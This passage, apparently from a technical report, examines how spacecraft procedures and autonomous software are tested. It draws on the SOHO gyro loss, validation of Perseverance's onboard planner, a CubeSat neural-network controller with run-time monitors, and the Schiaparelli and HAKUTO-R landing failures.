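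A wrong value produces a warning, which the tool either records or shows to an operator, who decides whether to continue. If the satellite does not reply, the tool stops. A procedure with any warning or error does not count as validated.

Monari tried the tool on 32 cases derived from four procedures that Argotec's controllers had already validated. It correctly rejected the 23 cases that should have failed. Fourteen of the 32 ended before the tool needed the replica, which is useful because engineers often have to wait for one. In one case the procedure was correct but the satellite started in the wrong mode, and the tool rightly did not validate it. A pass therefore applies to a procedure only when the satellite starts in the state that was tested.

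Even if the 23 cases had been a random sample of all possible mistakes, catching every one would show only that the tool misses fewer than about 12% of possible mistakes. Monari reports that false passes occurred in earlier trials and warns against trusting the tool too much.

A sample report in the thesis shows how a false pass could arise. The tool commanded the satellite's radio to transmit as well as receive, waited, and then read the radio's mode. The mode was correct, so the procedure passed. But that reading is timestamped more than nine minutes earlier than the reading before it, although the whole test took only 26 seconds. If the timestamps are correct, the radio was already in the right mode before the test began, and the check would have passed even if the command had done nothing. Rejecting readings older than the command would prevent this.

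ESA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) plan to write procedures for all their future missions in a new language. In *Automated Monitoring and Control Test and Operations Procedure Management and Execution*, Steininger, Peters and colleagues (2025) explain that people used to write procedures for other people and left out what they expected the reader to know. In the new language, the writer can give each step preconditions, a confirmation, and a watchdog that runs alongside the step and takes over if something goes wrong. Software checks every change against a model of the whole space system and tests it in simulation, and engineers review important changes before release. The writer still has to know which conditions matter, and the person who wrote a crucial change for SOHO didn't know them.

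### The missing command on SOHO

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) is a joint ESA and NASA spacecraft that observes the Sun from a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Operators lost contact with it in June 1998. The NASA/ESA (1998) investigation report found nothing wrong with the spacecraft and attributed the loss to a series of errors made on the ground. Two of these errors were in stored command sequences that ran on the ground, as Argotec's procedures do, so no uploaded program was at fault.

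SOHO had three gyroscopes for measuring its roll, the rotation around the axis that points at the Sun. Gyro A controlled roll in safe mode, the emergency state in which the spacecraft keeps facing the Sun until operators intervene. Gyro B raised an alarm if the spacecraft rolled too fast. Gyro C measured roll for the main control computer when it used the thrusters.

Gyros wear out, so in early 1997 the operations team changed several sequences to run them less. One of these, A_CONFIG_N, set up the gyros after a calibration, and the team added an option to stop gyro A. Any sequence that stopped gyro A also had to turn on a software function that would restart the gyro in safe mode. The person who made the change did not know the spacecraft well enough and left out the command to turn on that function.

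Operators first used the new option on 24 June 1998, during a compressed schedule that they had never tried before. A second faulty sequence left gyro B on its high setting, so that it reported 20 times the true roll rate. The two mistakes then combined over about five and a half hours (times are US Eastern):

1. At 7:16 p.m. gyro B's false reading put SOHO into safe mode. Gyro A did not restart. The operators corrected gyro B's setting but did not notice that gyro A had stopped.
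2. During the recovery, the control computer switched to gyro A. It corrected the gyro's zero reading for a drift that a stopped gyro does not have, and so calculated a slow roll that did not exist. After about 14 minutes the imaginary error had reached roughly 0.14 degrees, and the computer fired thrusters to correct it.
3. The thrusters made SOHO roll for real. Gyro B detected this correctly, and at 10:35 p.m. the spacecraft went into safe mode again.
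4. Gyro A still read zero, so the team concluded that gyro B was faulty and switched it off. They started another recovery, and the thrusters increased the roll with no alarm to stop them.
5. At 12:38 a.m. SOHO was no longer pointing closely enough at the Sun and entered safe mode a third time. Without a working roll gyro, safe mode could not steady it. Contact ended about five minutes later.

ESA and NASA later recovered the spacecraft. Either sequence error alone would probably have done little harm. If gyro A had been working, the false alarm would have led to an ordinary recovery, and a stopped gyro A mattered only if SOHO entered safe mode. The team had considered each change separately and had done little to study how the changes together might affect an emergency.

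### What simulation had shown

The operations team checked its modified sequences on a NASA simulator. Nobody went through the code line by line, and nobody outside the team reviewed it. The NASA/ESA report does not mention a test in which the simulated spacecraft entered safe mode after gyro A had been stopped. Without such a test, the modified sequence would have appeared to work, because the spacecraft needed gyro A only in an emergency. The simulator also lacked some of the changes engineers had made to the flight software since launch, so its results would have been uncertain even with that test.

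Flight use had not exposed the fault either, because the faulty branch had never run in the seventeen months since the change. The operators had calibrated the gyros twice in that time, in April and September 1997, but without the new option.

Simulation did produce one warning, when NASA's simulator showed problems with the planned schedule and disagreed with ESA's. The disagreement concerned a later scientific manoeuvre, so it may have been unrelated to the gyros. The team went ahead while engineers were still investigating, which made the test of little use as a check on the operation. When SOHO entered safe mode for the second time, one of the two specialists who knew the spacecraft best was busy comparing the simulators' results.

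### Whether an automated check would have caught it

The change to A_CONFIG_N would probably have passed a test that compared each command with its expected telemetry, because its commands were valid and gyro A stopped as intended. The missing command produced no telemetry to compare, and someone who did not know it was needed would not have written a check for it.

A rule about the state of the whole spacecraft would have worked better: at the end of every sequence, either gyro A must be spinning or its automatic restart must be on. SOHO's three relevant sequences compare as follows:

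| Sequence | Gyro A spinning | Automatic restart on | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the gyros | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stop the gyros | No | Yes | Yes |
| A_CONFIG_N with the new option | No | No | No |

A check of this rule would have failed in the first test of the new option, even without a simulated emergency. An engineer from Matra Marconi Space, which led the industrial team that built SOHO, had already told the operations team by email that they must turn the restart function back on every time they stopped gyro A, but nobody had made this a rule for all the sequences.

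An automated check during the emergency could also have saved the spacecraft. According to the NASA/ESA report, checking at any time in those hours whether gyro A was spinning would have prevented the loss. The written instructions already required this check before a recovery. SOHO had stored its last readings from before each emergency, but the old control centre could not display them conveniently, a problem reported in 1994. If the check had been an automatic precondition of the recovery procedure, it would have blocked the next command until somebody dealt with the stopped gyro.

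A stopped gyro gives a roll rate of zero, as does a working gyro on a spacecraft that is not rolling. A check that gyro A's rate was close to zero would have passed throughout the emergency, so the precondition had to test whether the gyro itself was spinning.

### Three hundred simulated starts

Testers can at least compare each version of a planner with the last when it goes through many releases, but a procedure that will run once has no earlier version to compare. Testers can still vary its starting state and the timing of events around it.

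To test the valve procedure, engineers might vary the battery charge, the valve's temperature and when other tasks need the processor. They draw each starting state from a distribution that describes the conditions they expect when the procedure runs. If 300 independent runs all pass, the upper bound on the probability of failure under that distribution is about 1%, at 95% confidence.

The operational profile here describes the engineers' uncertainty about a single occasion rather than how often each state occurs over years of use, so fresh telemetry can change it. Suppose the battery was below 70% in only 15 of the 300 runs, and the operators learn shortly before the upload that it is at 65%. Only those 15 runs resemble the real case, and 15 passes give a bound of about 18%. The operators could wait for the battery to charge, or run new simulations that start from the latest readings and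 vary only what they still don't know.

Two other mistakes can make 300 runs look like stronger evidence than they are. One is restarting every run from the same saved state. Unless something else varies, the simulator will repeat the same run, and 300 repetitions provide no more evidence than one. The other is counting runs in which the procedure refused to start. If its precondition correctly stopped it 60 times, only 240 runs tested the rest of the procedure, and the bound on the failure rate after a start rises to about 1.2%.

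None of this covers situations that the simulator doesn't model. If the real heater has a broken wire and the simulated one does not, the procedure can pass 300 or even 300,000 simulated runs and still fail on the spacecraft.

SOHO also shows why the choice of runs can matter more than their number. Three hundred normal runs of A_CONFIG_N, from 300 different starting states, could all have passed if none led to safe mode. A single run that ended in safe mode would have exposed the missing command, provided the simulator modelled gyro A and its restart function correctly.

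### Procedures written during an emergency

When operators write a procedure in response to a fault, they usually have to add that fault to the simulator first. They base both the simulated fault and the procedure on their own diagnosis, so if the diagnosis is wrong, both contain the same error.

SOHO's team believed that gyro A was working and gyro B was faulty. If they had simulated the spacecraft on that assumption and tested the command to switch off gyro B, the command would probably have passed from every starting state. A better test would have simulated both explanations for the gyros' disagreement and compared the results with the telemetry. An accurate simulation with gyro A stopped would have shown the thrusters firing and the roll increasing while gyro A still read zero, as happened in flight.

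The SOHO team had some time for such tests. The spacecraft's safe mode was meant to give engineers at least 48 hours to understand a problem, though with gyro A stopped it could not be relied on for that long. The team began the first recovery about two hours after the alarm and the second after 46 minutes. If one simulated recovery took two hours, a simulator running in real time could complete 24 in 48 hours. Twenty-four passes would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 12%, but the first run with gyro A stopped could have shown the team that they were about to switch off the wrong gyro.

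## Comparing simulation with flight on Perseverance and on a CubeSat

A procedure that runs only once gives engineers little chance to compare their simulator with reality. Two later systems gave them a better chance. The Perseverance rover has scheduled its own daily activities on Mars since October 2023. In 2026 a team led by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research company, published flight data from a small satellite steered by a neural network, and simulations of the same flight.

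### What Perseverance's planner decides

Earlier Mars rovers carried out their activities at fixed times. Operators had to guess how long each activity would take and how much energy it would use, and they guessed high to be safe. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities used 28% less than planned on average.

Perseverance's On-Board Planner, developed at JPL, receives a list of activities with priorities, time windows and conditions. For example, a photograph may have to wait until a drive has finished. The planner sets when each activity starts, when the rover sleeps to save energy, and when motors and instruments warm up before use. It takes the activities in order of priority and gives each a time that satisfies the constraints, without changing earlier choices. A second program can then start an activity somewhat earlier or later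 than scheduled. If an activity fails, or ends much earlier or later than expected, the planner makes a new schedule.

### An argument that the planner always finishes

The Remote Agent's planner could undo its choices and try again, so it sometimes ran out of time. JPL left this ability out of Perseverance's planner, mainly because the rover's computer is slow. The resulting schedules may not be the best possible, but the simpler method is much easier to analyse.

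In *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) gives an informal proof that the planner always finishes, because each part does a limited amount of work for a given list of activities. One part originally found the right warm-up time by repeated calculation, and the engineers replaced that calculation with a lookup table that takes the same time for any input. In the worst case, total work grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the list could multiply the work by about eight.

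The proof shows only that the planner finishes, which it would do even with a wrong heating table. The developers also used a static analyser, which looks for errors in code without running it, and tools that detect memory misuse during tests.

### 182 test cases and 59 problem reports

JPL began its test campaign in October 2021, eight months after the rover landed. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, describe four test systems, each more realistic than the one before:

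| Test system | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's own code | Trying out test cases quickly |
| Workstation simulator | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight computer as well | Timing, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Driving, photography and full rehearsals |

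Engineers did most of the Perseverance testing on ordinary computers, as they had for EO-1's release gates. The EO-1 tests were mainly variations on a typical week's work. Reich and Chien thought this was not enough for a more complicated vehicle in a less predictable place, so most of the 182 test cases for Perseverance each tested a single ability.

In one of these tests, activity B ran so long that activity C no longer fitted into its time window. Activity D came after C. If D required C to have finished, D should not run. If D required C either to have finished or not to have been scheduled, D should run, so that losing one activity would not stop the rest of the day's activities.

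In another test, an activity was supposed to run if either activity A had succeeded or activity X had not been scheduled. The testers made A fail, and X did not exist. The planner correctly held the activity back, because the requirements treat any condition that names a nonexistent activity as false. Someone who had not read that requirement would probably expect the activity to run, since X had not been scheduled, and a pass/fail check based on that expectation would have raised a false alarm.

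Scripts set up and ran the tests and collected the results, and whole groups of tests could run unattended. People still did most of the judging. An engineer wrote down the expected outcome of each case and looked through the results for anything unexplained, and senior testers then had to approve the report. Human review may catch odd behaviour that no rule covers, and it is feasible for 182 cases, though it would not be for 30,000.

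Testing produced 59 problem reports. Parjan and Gaines count 57 for the first release alone. Several of the critical ones concerned heating. The team either corrected the software or gave operators a rule for avoiding the problem. As with the Remote Agent, the testers picked the cases by hand, so these numbers don't give a failure rate.

### Old Martian days as test cases

The late start was a great advantage because it gave JPL real flight data to test with. JPL ran most of the tests for the first release in spring 2022, when Perseverance had been on Mars for more than a year. The testers took plans that the rover had carried out under the old system, eventually covering about 500 sols (Martian days), and converted them into the planner's format. Their simulations used the recorded temperatures, battery levels and durations. Reich and Chien report that JPL therefore dropped its formal programme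 of randomised tests, which would have been critical if the planner had taken control at landing.

Real days are a better guide to the operational profile than a distribution invented by testers, which EO-1's team had to use. If all 500 days had passed on one version and were independent, the zero-failure bound would be about 0.6% a day. But neighbouring days resemble each other, and 500 sols is only about three-quarters of a Martian year. Operators also wrote the old plans knowing that the rover would follow fixed times. With a flexible planner, they ask for different things, such as optional activities that run only if there is energy to spare, and the old plans contained none of these.

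### First uses on Mars

The team did not give the planner full control as soon as it had passed. Waldram (2025), in *Operations Rollout*, explains that most of the tests had used software-only simulation, so the team wanted evidence that their results applied to the real rover. It made three trials on Mars between May and July 2023:

1. The planner controlled the rover for about half an hour. It started activities early and late and stopped one that ran too long, but they were dummy activities that moved nothing.
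2. It managed contacts with Earth, sleep, waking and heating, again with dummy activities.
3. It ran the rover for a whole sol, with real engineering and scientific work.

All three trials succeeded. They provide almost no statistical evidence of reliability, since three passes are consistent with failure rates of up to 63%. They were much better at detecting a simulator that was wrong every time. On EO-1, the faulty transceiver rule passed every ground test and then failed in flight. A short trial like these would probably have exposed it at little risk.

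In August 2023 the team also rehearsed several days of operations on the rover's twin on Earth. The rehearsal met every objective in full except keeping the heating going during the switch from one plan to the next, which it met only in part.

### The operating record

The planner took over on 5 October 2023. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had carried out over 400 tactical plans covering more than 700 sols and 12,000 activities, and that it revised its schedule 16 times a day on average.

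By March 2025 the mission had filed 25 anomaly reports connected with the new way of working, out of 159 in total. Waldram notes that this count includes anything new in operations, and that people on the ground caught far more of the problems than the rover ran into. Six of the reports concerned activities that failed. Waldram divides their causes as follows, counting a half where two causes contributed:

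| Cause | Share of the six |
|---|---|
| Heating data and rules | 3.5 |
| The planner's flight software | 1.5 |
| Ground tools | 1 |

In one of the software cases, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, which exposed a flaw and led the rover to reject the plan. The heating problems came partly from new scripts on the ground, whose output people had to check by hand.

None of these anomalies led the team to return to the old system, which it has used only in special circumstances such as software updates and the weeks when the Sun blocks communication with Mars. The team had expected to switch back more readily. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, list the criteria for going back, including "If thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". Heating then caused more than half of the failed activities, but the team kept using the planner.

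Chien's count for September 2025 was 384 plans without a forced return. If the plans were independent and the software and its use had not changed, the chance of a forced return would be below about 0.8% per plan. But JPL switched on further abilities in 2024, and failures on Mars can cluster. An extreme example comes from the rover's driving software, which is separate from the planner and measures progress by tracking features in photographs of the ground. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34 of the software's failures, 42% of the total, came from one 75-metre stretch of featureless ground. From the paper's figures, it failed about once every 2 metres there and once every 900 metres elsewhere, so a rate estimated from the first 30 kilometres of driving would have been far too low for the next 75 metres.

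The rover also usually has more charge left than the ground model predicts, so operators add optional activities that the model would not allow, and 96% of these activities ran in a sample of more than 300 sols. The model's error is on the safe side for the battery, but Hazelrig and colleagues say the heating workarounds reduce the planner's margins, sometimes to below zero.

Operators still simulate each new plan before sending it. They originally planned to simulate every way the day might unfold and remove the bad outcomes. Now they simulate only the most likely course and respond to problems as they occur, relying on the plan's constraints and the rover's fault protection for the cases they don't simulate. A single run will catch a command that is bound to fail, but it is very weak evidence about anything that depends on how the day unfolds.

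### A neural network that points a satellite

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network on a CubeSat about the size of a large shoebox. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It chose which way the satellite should face, and the ordinary attitude control system turned it.

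The network had learned through reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in simulation with a reward for good results. Nobody wrote its rules, so engineers could not review them line by line, as they could have reviewed SOHO's command sequences. They tested its behaviour in stages instead:

1. They ran thousands of tests on a simple textbook model of the satellite's motion.
2. They moved to a more detailed simulation of the actual satellite.
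3. In ten processor-in-the-loop tests, the network ran on the spacecraft's type of processor and exchanged messages with a simulator on another computer.
4. In eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, its commands also passed through a copy of the satellite's attitude control board.
5. They flew it.

"In the loop" means the simulator responds to each decision and sends back the new state. Engineers often test a processor by playing recorded data to it instead, which can show that the software runs but not where its decisions would lead.

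The processor tests revealed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns and that the directions it sent were calculated incorrectly. The team corrected both problems before flight.

These later stages were too small to establish a failure rate. Even if all eight hardware tests had passed on one build, they would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. Three thousand passes on the textbook model would lower that bound to 0.1%, but only for a satellite that behaves like the model. Ten tests on the right processor found two problems that mattered in flight, which is probably more than another thousand simple runs would have found.

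### How closely the simulations matched the flight

In orbit, the network kept the sensor on its target, then turned it away when the Sun came too close. Hobbs and colleagues compared the flight with the textbook model, the processor tests and the hardware tests. Most of the time, the satellite's attitude differed from the simulated one by less than 5 degrees. The differences were largest while the satellite settled after a big turn.

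The team made these comparisons after the flight, starting each simulation from the satellite's actual initial state. Hobbs and colleagues explain that nobody can know that state precisely days or weeks in advance, so tests before a flight can give only trends and a range of likely results. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that the simulators reproduced the satellite's motion, but they do not test a forecast. To test one, the team would have had to publish a range before the flight and then check whether the result fell inside it.

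With an error of 5 degrees, a run that keeps the sensor at least 60 degrees from the Sun in simulation would still pass in orbit, but one that lets it come as close as 47 degrees might fail. Testers could allow for this error by requiring 50 degrees in simulation, although the larger errors after big turns might require a larger margin.

### Two kinds of run-time monitor

Ground tests can't cover every situation a satellite will encounter, so Hobbs and colleagues add run-time monitors. One kind, a guardrail, enforces hard limits by passing safe commands from the controller to the vehicle and changing unsafe ones. Some guardrails switch to a simpler backup controller. Others act as filters and look for the permitted command closest to the original.

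For example, a filter might let the sensor approach the 45-degree limit at no more than a tenth of the remaining margin per second. At 50 degrees from the Sun the margin is 5 degrees, so the fastest permitted approach is 0.5 degrees per second. At 46 degrees it is 0.1, and at 45 it is zero. If the network commands 0.8 degrees per second at 50 degrees, the filter reduces this to 0.5.

The filter does not depend on why the network made a bad choice, so it can help in situations that nobody simulated. It still needs the Sun's correct position, and the satellite has to turn as commanded. If a misaligned instrument put the Sun 10 degrees from its true position, the filter would enforce the limit around the wrong point. Hobbs and colleagues leave their results on guardrails to a later paper.

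They do report on the other kind of monitor, a watchdog, which raises a warning but does not intervene. Theirs is BetterNet, a statistical model they fitted to simulated runs to relate activity inside the neural network to how well the network then performed. In flight, it predicts the chance of meeting both the pointing and the Sun requirement. It also produces an outlier score, which is high when the situation does not resemble the data used to fit the model.

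### A familiar situation and a missed requirement

During the flight, the watchdog's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. At about 1,250 seconds the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement, because it was turning away from the Sun. The outlier score stayed low throughout.

Both numbers were reasonable, though they may seem to contradict each other. The simulated data included cases in which the Sun approached the target, so the situation was familiar to the network, and in such cases it often has to give up one requirement to meet the other. Pointing the sensor 30 degrees off target, on the side away from the Sun, adds at most 30 degrees to its distance from the Sun. If the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target, this is not enough to reach 45 degrees, and no controller could satisfy both requirements.

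A low outlier score therefore means that the watchdog's data includes similar cases and that its prediction, favourable or not, deserves some trust. A high score would have given operators reason to doubt even a favourable prediction.

The warning came nearly six minutes early, long enough to be useful. But a low orbit takes about 90 minutes, so in six minutes the Sun's direction can shift by more than 20 degrees relative to a target that turns with the orbit. A simple calculation of the Sun's changing direction might have given the same warning. One correct prediction is also weak evidence of how often the watchdog would raise false alarms or miss a failure.

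The watchdog's outlier score is also limited because it depends on the network's inputs. The score should rise if an unmodelled situation produces unusual inputs. But the misaligned instrument would send the network ordinary numbers, so the score could stay low while the sensor pointed too close to the Sun.

### Betting on the next real trial

Hobbs and colleagues had many simulated runs and very few real ones, and compared them by plotting them together. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) proposes a way to combine simulated and real runs in one estimate of a robot's average performance. The method uses the simulators to place bets with imaginary money on each real trial.

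Before a trial, the method combines the simulators' predictions into an expected result m with variance v. It compares m with the current estimate, τ, and bets that the next real result will fall on the same side of τ as m does. The size of the bet is

b = λ × |m − τ| / v, up to a maximum of 1,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the betting more or less cautious. The bet is large when the simulators disagree strongly with the current estimate and their predictions vary little. After the trial, the imaginary wealth grows or shrinks, simulators that predicted well gain influence, and the new estimate is the average of all real results so far, weighted by the bets.

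Suppose a robot arm's placement error can range from 0 to 1 and the first guess is 0.5. Simulator A predicts an average error of 0.2 and simulator B predicts 0.6, each with a variance of 0.1. They start with equal influence, and λ is 0.5.

| Trial | Simulators' prediction | Estimate before | Bet | Real result | Wealth after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 on a lower result | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
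| 2 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 on a higher result | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.26 |

The first bet wins. Simulator A was closer, so its influence rises from 50% to about 60% and the combined prediction moves towards it. The second bet was smaller and loses, and its smaller size means the second result counts for less. The final estimate is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary average of the two results.

If the trials are independent and made under the same conditions, each is equally informative, and unequal weights fixed in advance could only make the average less precise. Any improvement must come from how the bets respond to earlier results. The bets are larger the further the estimate is from the simulators' prediction, so new results can move it quickly when it is far away but hardly move it when it is close. This helps if the simulators are roughly right, but if they share an error, the estimate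 can get stuck near the wrong value.

Wealth gives some warning of this. If the bets have no real advantage, the chance of finishing with at least 20 times the initial wealth is at most 1 in 20, so large gains suggest that the simulators provide useful information. Mahboob and colleagues caution that this bound is not the probability that the estimate beats an ordinary average.

A test of the method used a real robot arm that moved a small bucket to a target about 10 centimetres away. The "simulators" were banks of up to 172 invented probability distributions, with no model of the arm. Most banks gave a more accurate estimate than the ordinary average, especially in later trials, but a bank deliberately skewed towards low values did not help. The evidence is weaker than 90 test runs would suggest, because the runs were overlapping windows of 30 trials from the same set of 119, and at most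 three such windows could have no trials in common.

The method is also unsuited to rare failures. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, and all 30 real trials succeed, every weighted average of the results is 0, regardless of the simulators' output. The zero-failure upper bound on the failure rate from those 30 trials is still about 10%.

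## Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R, two landings outside what had been simulated

Perseverance's planner had three short trials on Mars before it took control, but a lander gets only one attempt. Engineers also cannot rehearse the whole descent on Earth, where the gravity and air are different, so they depend on simulation even more than the teams in the earlier cases did. ESA lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars in October 2016, and the Japanese company ispace lost its HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander on the Moon in April 2023. Both crashed after encountering conditions that engineers had simulated incorrectly or not at all.

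### Two thousand simulated landings

In a Monte Carlo campaign, a program draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, simulates one landing with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. Prince, Desai and colleagues describe such a campaign for Phoenix, a NASA lander that reached Mars in May 2008, in *Mars Phoenix Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation Design and Modelling Analysis*. They used sets of 2,000 profiles of air density and wind. They also varied the entry angle, parachute drag, the lander's mass and balance, engine thrust, motion sensor and radar errors, and the slope of the ground. Because Phoenix would land only once, these distributions describe the engineers' uncertainty about that landing.

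The oracle was a list of numerical limits. These are some of them, with the number of runs out of 2,000 that broke each one:

| Limit | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|
| Capsule tilted less than 10° when the parachute opens | 1 |
| Rotation below 100° per second when the lander leaves the parachute | 27 |
| Vertical speed at touchdown between 1.4 and 3.4 m/s | 22 |
| Horizontal speed at touchdown below 1.4 m/s | 13 |
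| Fuel margin above 5% | 0 |

The engineers also checked the simulated landing points. An ellipse 103 km long and 20 km wide contained 99% of them, which met the design requirement.

Prince and colleagues report 59 violations in total, or about 3%. The rows add up to 63, perhaps because some runs broke two limits. The team accepted this result, partly because it thought many of the violations were false alarms. To run faster, the simulation used a simplified model of how a capsule swings under its parachute. That model predicted an average rotation of 37° per second when the lander separated, while a more detailed one predicted 12° per second. Phoenix's parachute model therefore probably erred on the safe side, unlike Schiaparelli's.

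Later campaigns were larger. One for the Curiosity rover had 682 random inputs and 8,001 runs (Way, *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*). NASA engineers still use the method for Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that will land on Saturn's moon Titan (Pensado, Winski and colleagues, *Dragonfly Mission Entry and Descent Modeling and Simulation Overview*, 2025).

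### How Schiaparelli came to calculate a negative altitude

ESA built Schiaparelli to practise landing before a larger mission. The lander tracked which way it was pointing by adding up measurements from a rotation sensor. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of the official inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the capsule began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second. It briefly rotated faster than the sensor could measure, so the sensor raised a "saturation flag".
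2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the capsule was rotating steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. In fact it was swinging to and fro. The software's estimate of its attitude, the direction it was pointing, ended up wrong by about 165°, as if the capsule were almost upside down.
3. The swinging died away, the heat shield dropped off, and the radar began to measure the distance to the ground correctly.
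4. The software combined the radar distance with the wrong attitude and calculated a negative altitude.
5. A check found that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed. After more than five seconds of disagreement, the software used the radar readings anyway, because the lander could not land without them. It kept the wrong attitude.
6. Since the calculated altitude was below the height for releasing the parachute, the software released it and fired the thrusters. It switched them off after 3 seconds.
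7. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

The software calculated a negative altitude because it converted the slanting radar distance into a height by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's angle from the vertical. This cosine is close to 1 when a lander hangs upright, but at 165° it is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km became a height of about −3.6 km.

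The same number explains why the burn was so short. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* says it should have lasted 30 seconds. The software switched off the thrusters once the lander's energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a threshold. At a height of −3.6 km on Mars, that energy is negative at any speed below about 160 metres per second.

### The parachute model and the sensor setting

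ESA relied on a single simulator of the whole descent to show that Schiaparelli could land. The simulator's parachute model left out area oscillations, in which a parachute opened at supersonic speed repeatedly widens and narrows, making its pull on the capsule rise and fall sharply. The inquiry board concluded that these oscillations alone could explain the fast rotation. NASA's wind tunnel tests and earlier flights had shown that such motion should be expected. ESA had cancelled a drop test of the parachute, but the board found that the test would not have exposed the error because it would have taken place below the speed of sound.

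The engineers also wrongly believed that the saturation flag stayed up for only 15 milliseconds. Lakdawalla (2016) quotes an ESA statement that the saturation lasted about one second. If one second produced an error of 165°, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of about 2.5°. The board thought that Schiaparelli would probably have landed successfully with the shorter setting.

Nobody recorded the real duration when accepting the sensor from its supplier, and nobody later tested how the sensor behaved at its limit. The main contractor, rather than the supplier, wrote the sensor's mathematical model for the simulations. Engineers had a copy of the sensor on a test bench, but they used it only to check electrical connections and the signs of its readings. They could not feed it simulated motion.

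The board recommended that the parachute model be improved, that suppliers validate the equipment models, and that NASA review the parachute model for the next mission. It also wanted engineers to add worst-case analysis to their Monte Carlo runs by finding the inputs that matter most and combining their worst expected values.

### HAKUTO-R at the crater rim

ispace's lander started its descent from about 100 km above the Moon. It estimated its altitude from the motion it had measured since a known starting point, and checked this estimate against a laser rangefinder pointed at the ground. SpaceNews reports that the two figures had converged before the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where it was due to land.

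At the rim the ground dropped about 3 km, so the measured altitude suddenly rose by as much. The software had a filter that rejected any altitude reading too far from its own estimate, to protect the lander from a faulty rangefinder. According to ispace (2023), the filter wrongly treated the jump as a fault and rejected the rangefinder's readings from then on.

The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for the last moments before touchdown. But it was still about 5 km up when its software estimated its altitude as zero. At 1 metre per second, the remaining descent would have taken about 83 minutes. The lander ran out of fuel and fell, hitting the Moon at more than 100 metres per second. The company did not explain in its announcement how a jump of 3 km led to an error of 5 km.

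ispace had originally planned to land on a plain called Lacus Somniorum. It changed the site after the critical design review of February 2021, to make the mission more useful to its customers. Quartz puts the decision months before the launch in December 2022, while Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, puts it only one month before. ispace acknowledged that the simulations "did not adequately incorporate" the terrain along the new route. Its technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, put it more bluntly to AP (2023), saying that they did not include the terrain of the new site. The American company Draper had written the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

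ispace lost another lander in June 2025, but ispace (2025) traced that crash to a hardware fault in the laser rangefinder and ruled out the guidance software.

### Whether more runs would have helped

Simulations before the flight had already shown that Schiaparelli could rotate faster than 150° per second, but nobody studied worse combinations of conditions. More runs would probably have produced more of these cases, including some that might have exceeded the sensor's limit. But as long as the engineers believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, such a run would have shown a small attitude error followed by a normal landing. Correcting the parachute model alone might not have exposed the danger either.

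The saturation that destroyed Schiaparelli was therefore an unmodelled situation. The formula for such situations implies that no number of passed runs could have put an upper bound on its probability.

The testers left out the crater rim, an ordinary part of this landing, although HAKUTO-R's simulator could probably have produced it. Mehta reports that ispace's simulations used real terrain data, so the engineers needed to load the terrain along the new route. Even a million runs over a plain would not have included the 3 km drop, but one run over the actual terrain might have been enough, because the planned route crossed the rim.

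Changing the landing site affected the evidence much as changing the software would have. The earlier runs were still valid for the plain but provided little evidence about the crater. ispace did not need to foresee the filter's failure to know that the new route needed its own runs.

### What a different oracle could have caught

A check for impossible altitudes would probably have found nothing wrong in either set of simulations. Schiaparelli's altitude estimate became negative only because the flag lasted so long, and HAKUTO-R's estimate went wrong only after the filter rejected the reading at the rim. If the simulators had reproduced those errors, the simulated landers would have crashed, and the ordinary limits on touchdown speed would have caught the crashes.

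Checking how close each sensor came to its limit would have been more useful for Schiaparelli. A simulated run can end in a gentle touchdown even if the rotation sensor has almost saturated, so a check of the touchdown alone will pass it. Flagging every run in which the sensor exceeded, say, 80% of its range might have led someone to ask what happened at 100%. This kind of check would not have helped HAKUTO-R until its simulations included the crater rim.

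A check for impossible altitudes would have been much more valuable on board, as a run-time monitor. The inquiry board recommended that the software check for negative altitudes and for overly fast changes, such as from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. It thought Schiaparelli might still have landed if the software had also had a backup mode, for example one that used the radar to work out which way was down. Detecting the error would not have been enough without a backup, since Schiaparelli's software did detect that its measurements disagreed but still combined them.

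HAKUTO-R shows that such checks can also do harm, since the filter that led to its crash was a plausibility check. A lander above the ground cannot have a negative altitude, but its measured altitude can suddenly jump by 3 km when it crosses a cliff, even if the rangefinder is working correctly. A rule against rapid changes could therefore reject correct readings, as ispace's filter did, unless it allowed for the terrain.

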